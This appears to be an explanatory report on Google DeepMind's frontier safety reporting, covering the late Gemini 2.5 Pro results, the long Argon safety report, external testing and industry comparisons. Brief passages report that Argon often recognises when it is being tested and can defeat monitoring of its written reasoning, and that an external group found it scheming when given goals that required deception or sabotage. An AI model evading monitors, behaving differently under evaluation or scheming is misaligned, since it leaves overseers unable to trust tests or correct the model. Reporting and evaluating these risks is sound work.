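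The tracked level has the same name as the two abilities in Phuong's 2025 paper, and Google describes it as the potential to undermine or evade human oversight without additional mitigations. If a model may be near that level, its developer can no longer rely only on the model's inability to do this, and also needs either evidence about what the model tends to do or controls that would work even if the model tried to get around them. Google assessed Argon's alignment and the overall risk of losing control, and built a system to monitor its agents and respond to what they do.

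Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises when it is being tested much more often than earlier models did, and he sees evidence both for and against this having affected its results. He also reports that the model can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

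## Have the reports been open enough for outsiders to judge?

Outsiders can learn a good deal about Google's dangerous-capability tests, but they have to take most of the results on trust. In 2025 Google published its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people had started using the model, and critics accused the company of breaking public promises. Google reported on Gemini 4 Argon much faster and at far greater length. But an experienced reader still could not tell what some of the scores meant, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

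### The late results for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without publishing a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Fortune, 9 April), Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that the omission appeared to break several promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include dangerous-capability tests, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

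A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests but gave no results from them. In it, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon".

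A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its word "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The company said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the model fully available, and a fuller safety report "once per model family".

This defence depends on treating a preview differently from a release. The public could already use the preview through Google's AI Studio website, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. The distinction is weak as a safety argument, because calling a model a preview does not make its abilities less dangerous. It is a better answer to the literal charge that Google broke the White House pledge, because the passages Fortune quoted set no deadline.

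Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had access. He also worried that with one report per model family, Google might stop publishing results for versions it had adapted for coding or cyber-security, which can behave very differently from the original.

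Google's later account does not rule out Bankston's first explanation. In the revised *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level. The gap between the alert thresholds and the critical levels exists partly to allow this inference from one round of testing to the next. Google could therefore launch a model before finishing its tests and still follow its own framework.

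In the April card, Google said it had carried out the framework tests before release. In May it reworded the passage and removed that statement. The change may be only editorial, but readers cannot tell whether Google knew at launch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyber-attacks.

In the May card, Google also replaced the promise of a separate report "coming soon" with about nine pages of dangerous-capability results, covering all four of the framework's domains. The public had these results about six weeks after the release, before the technical report came out in June. Google may have published a first set earlier, since it noted in the May card that it had corrected some of the figures.

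Six weeks was faster than Google had managed with Gemini 1.5, which it announced in February 2024. The report that Mowshowitz reviewed for its dangerous-capability results appeared about three months later, in May. The AI newsletter synthedia pointed out in *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research* that the 25 April version of the Gemini 1.5 report had 77 pages and the version on Google's server in May had 153, with nothing to mark what the company had added. Google did date its 2025 model cards and explain some of the changes, but it did not mention removing the promise.

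The dispute continued after the results were published. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the model without key safety information, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The campaign group PauseAI published their letter. The information was public by then, so the remaining complaint was about the delay. Google published the Argon report within about a week of introducing the model.

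### Scores without a scale

Some readers who follow AI safety closely welcomed the 2024 study because it described Google DeepMind's tests in detail. They also welcomed the release of some tests, which lets outsiders check them for flaws and other developers use them. Google wrote in the May 2025 card that its own capture-the-flag challenges were public and ran on Inspect, the UK government's software for testing AI models.

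The tests that outsiders can inspect most easily may be the least informative about current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved most of the published set, so running it on a newer model would reveal little. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because the solutions may end up in the training data for later models.

Mowshowitz was fairly satisfied with Google's openness in 2024. In his review, *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, he asked "Where are the results?" about the company's red-teaming, external tests and assurance evaluations. He later summarised findings from the external tests and assurance evaluations, so the complaint is strongest for red-teaming. He concluded that the testing process "seems robust" and was happy with what Google had done. His verdict rested partly on his view that a model of that strength posed little risk anyway.

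He was less satisfied with the figures for ordinary performance. Google often gave no baseline, so he could not tell whether a score was impressive. He noted that the company could easily have picked tests that flattered its models, but presumed that it was "at heart playing fair".

Even a detailed report can be hard to interpret, as the May 2025 card shows. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved on average "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. A table in the same card gave the model an average score of 0.73, where 1 matches a good human-written solution. Google had recalculated the table with METR's best-of-several-runs method and seems to have left the older sentence in place. Both figures may correctly describe the same runs, the lower one for typical attempts and the higher one for the best attempts, but they give very different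 impressions of how close the model was to an expert.

Readers also need to know what score would have caused concern. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google said its alert threshold for this domain was a specific average score, but it did not give the number. Outsiders can see the result and Google's conclusion, but they cannot compare the result with the threshold themselves.

Google published some information that makes its scores easier to trust. In an appendix to the May card, it described how staff checked the tests for errors. They read the best, median and worst runs on RE-Bench and at least one attempt in each hacking environment, choosing a successful attempt if there was one. They also used AI to look for obvious cheating and found none. Google warned that Gemini 1.5 Pro's hacking scores had risen significantly since it first reported them, probably because of further training and better agent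 software. Comparing a new model with the 2024 figures would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

The Argon safety report has 217 pages. Google said it had expanded its reporting because fast-advancing capabilities called for more transparency and accountability to the public. Mowshowitz welcomed the length, writing "This is The Way," but found the report frustrating. He wrote that it often focused on the wrong details and that he often "had no way to tell" what its scores meant. He had made much the same complaint in 2024 about the performance figures in a report about two-thirds as long.

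He also accused Google of selective comparison. It compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, and he thought it had chosen the measures so that Argon always won. His clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Because sycophancy concerns everyday behaviour, the example does not undermine the findings on cyber-attacks or biological weapons, but it gives readers a reason to check which older model Google has used for comparison.

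Google described Argon's safeguards vaguely, which Mowshowitz attributed to trade secrets. The vagueness matters more for Argon than for earlier models. When Google concludes that a model falls well short of a critical level, its case for release relies mainly on the test results. Argon's results were less reassuring, so Google's case for releasing it depends on how well the safeguards work.

Mowshowitz saw a related problem in the move towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement. He thought this could work in a company with a strong safety culture but would fail if its leaders only wanted to look safe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's decisions had seemed reasonable to him so far, but he complained that none of the companies would commit to anything. An overall judgement is also much harder for outsiders to dispute than a score they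 can compare with a fixed limit.

### What outside testers could do

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google paid several independent groups to run their own tests. *Gemini 2.5* describes them as including civil society and commercial organisations but does not name them. They had much the same access as outside testers had to Gemini 1.5. They worked through AI Studio, which limited how far they could turn down the safety filters.

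The groups again wrote their own reports, and also gave Google their prompts and the model's answers. Google's experts again rated the findings and noted whether any crossed a critical capability level. The public got Google's summary, so Google controlled the official interpretation of the findings and decided how much of them to publish.

The summary is fairly informative about methods. To test whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, a team of specialists played attackers in a realistic scenario and used it to build a plan within set limits on time and resources. The plan was then graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. The testers found the model's information detailed and often accurate, but its steps too general to enable an attacker. This result matters more for chemistry, where Google had left the open questions to outsiders.

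Another group tested the model for scheming by giving it goals that required deception or sabotage. The group judged the model's ability to scheme similar to that of other models. In the runs where the model did scheme, the group did not think it capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Google published no scores for this or any other external test, although some groups had written quantitative reports. On radicalisation and harm to democracy, Google described what the testers had examined but not what they had found.

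The testers worked on a preview version from May 2025, so their findings almost certainly came too late to inform the March launch. They also did not test the final version. Their results are useful evidence about the model family, but not an outside check on either release decision.

It is also unclear whether any government tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British government's AI institute, but Nolan and Kahn reported that a Google spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had received this one. At Seoul, Google had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risk. Google did not mention government institutes in its June account of external testing.

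Google also took part in an assessment by METR in 2026. METR built RE-Bench, so it is better placed than most readers to notice when a company has not tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. How much outsiders can learn from any such assessment depends on which models and records the assessors see and whether they can publish an unfavourable finding without the company's consent.

### Google beside its competitors

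Like Google, other developers published late or thin reports in early 2025. OpenAI released its Deep Research model weeks before publishing the safety document for it, and then said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because that model was not at the frontier. Critics also said Meta's account of Llama 4 lacked detail.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades leading AI developers in its AI Safety Index. An earlier edition found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported any testing for high-risk capabilities such as help with biological or cyber-terrorism, according to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki* in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. By this measure Google was among the most open companies, but the institute found that even the three that reported testing often lacked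 a clear rationale or rigorous standards.

The July 2026 edition gave Google DeepMind a C overall, level with OpenAI and behind Anthropic's C+, according to the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. Meta received a D+. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Information sharing was only one of the six, so the overall C is not a grade for Google's reports. The reviewers used public data and information the companies supplied, so they could judge what Google disclosed but not verify its test results. They finished before Google published the Argon report.

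The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). This charge is separate from the one about late publication, because a company can report its results promptly and in full while loosening the rules for what it must do about them.

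### Criticism of the tests themselves

The 2024 study also drew criticism, but for its methods. In an online discussion, one reader thought the code-vulnerability tests were so flawed that the team should probably have left them out. The same reader doubted the persuasion tests because Phuong's team had told the model whom to influence and what to get them to do, which an AI system acting on its own would first have to work out. Another participant also doubted how much the persuasion tests could prove but considered them well worth reporting. The near-chance scores that Google later reported in *Gemma 2* support the criticism of the vulnerability tests.

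Bankston and the British lawmakers wanted Google to publish its results on time, whichever tests it had used. According to the May 2025 card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions. There is no public evidence that Phuong decided when to publish or how much to disclose. Google itself reported some weaknesses in her team's tests, including that the 2024 hacking challenges could no longer measure much by 2025.
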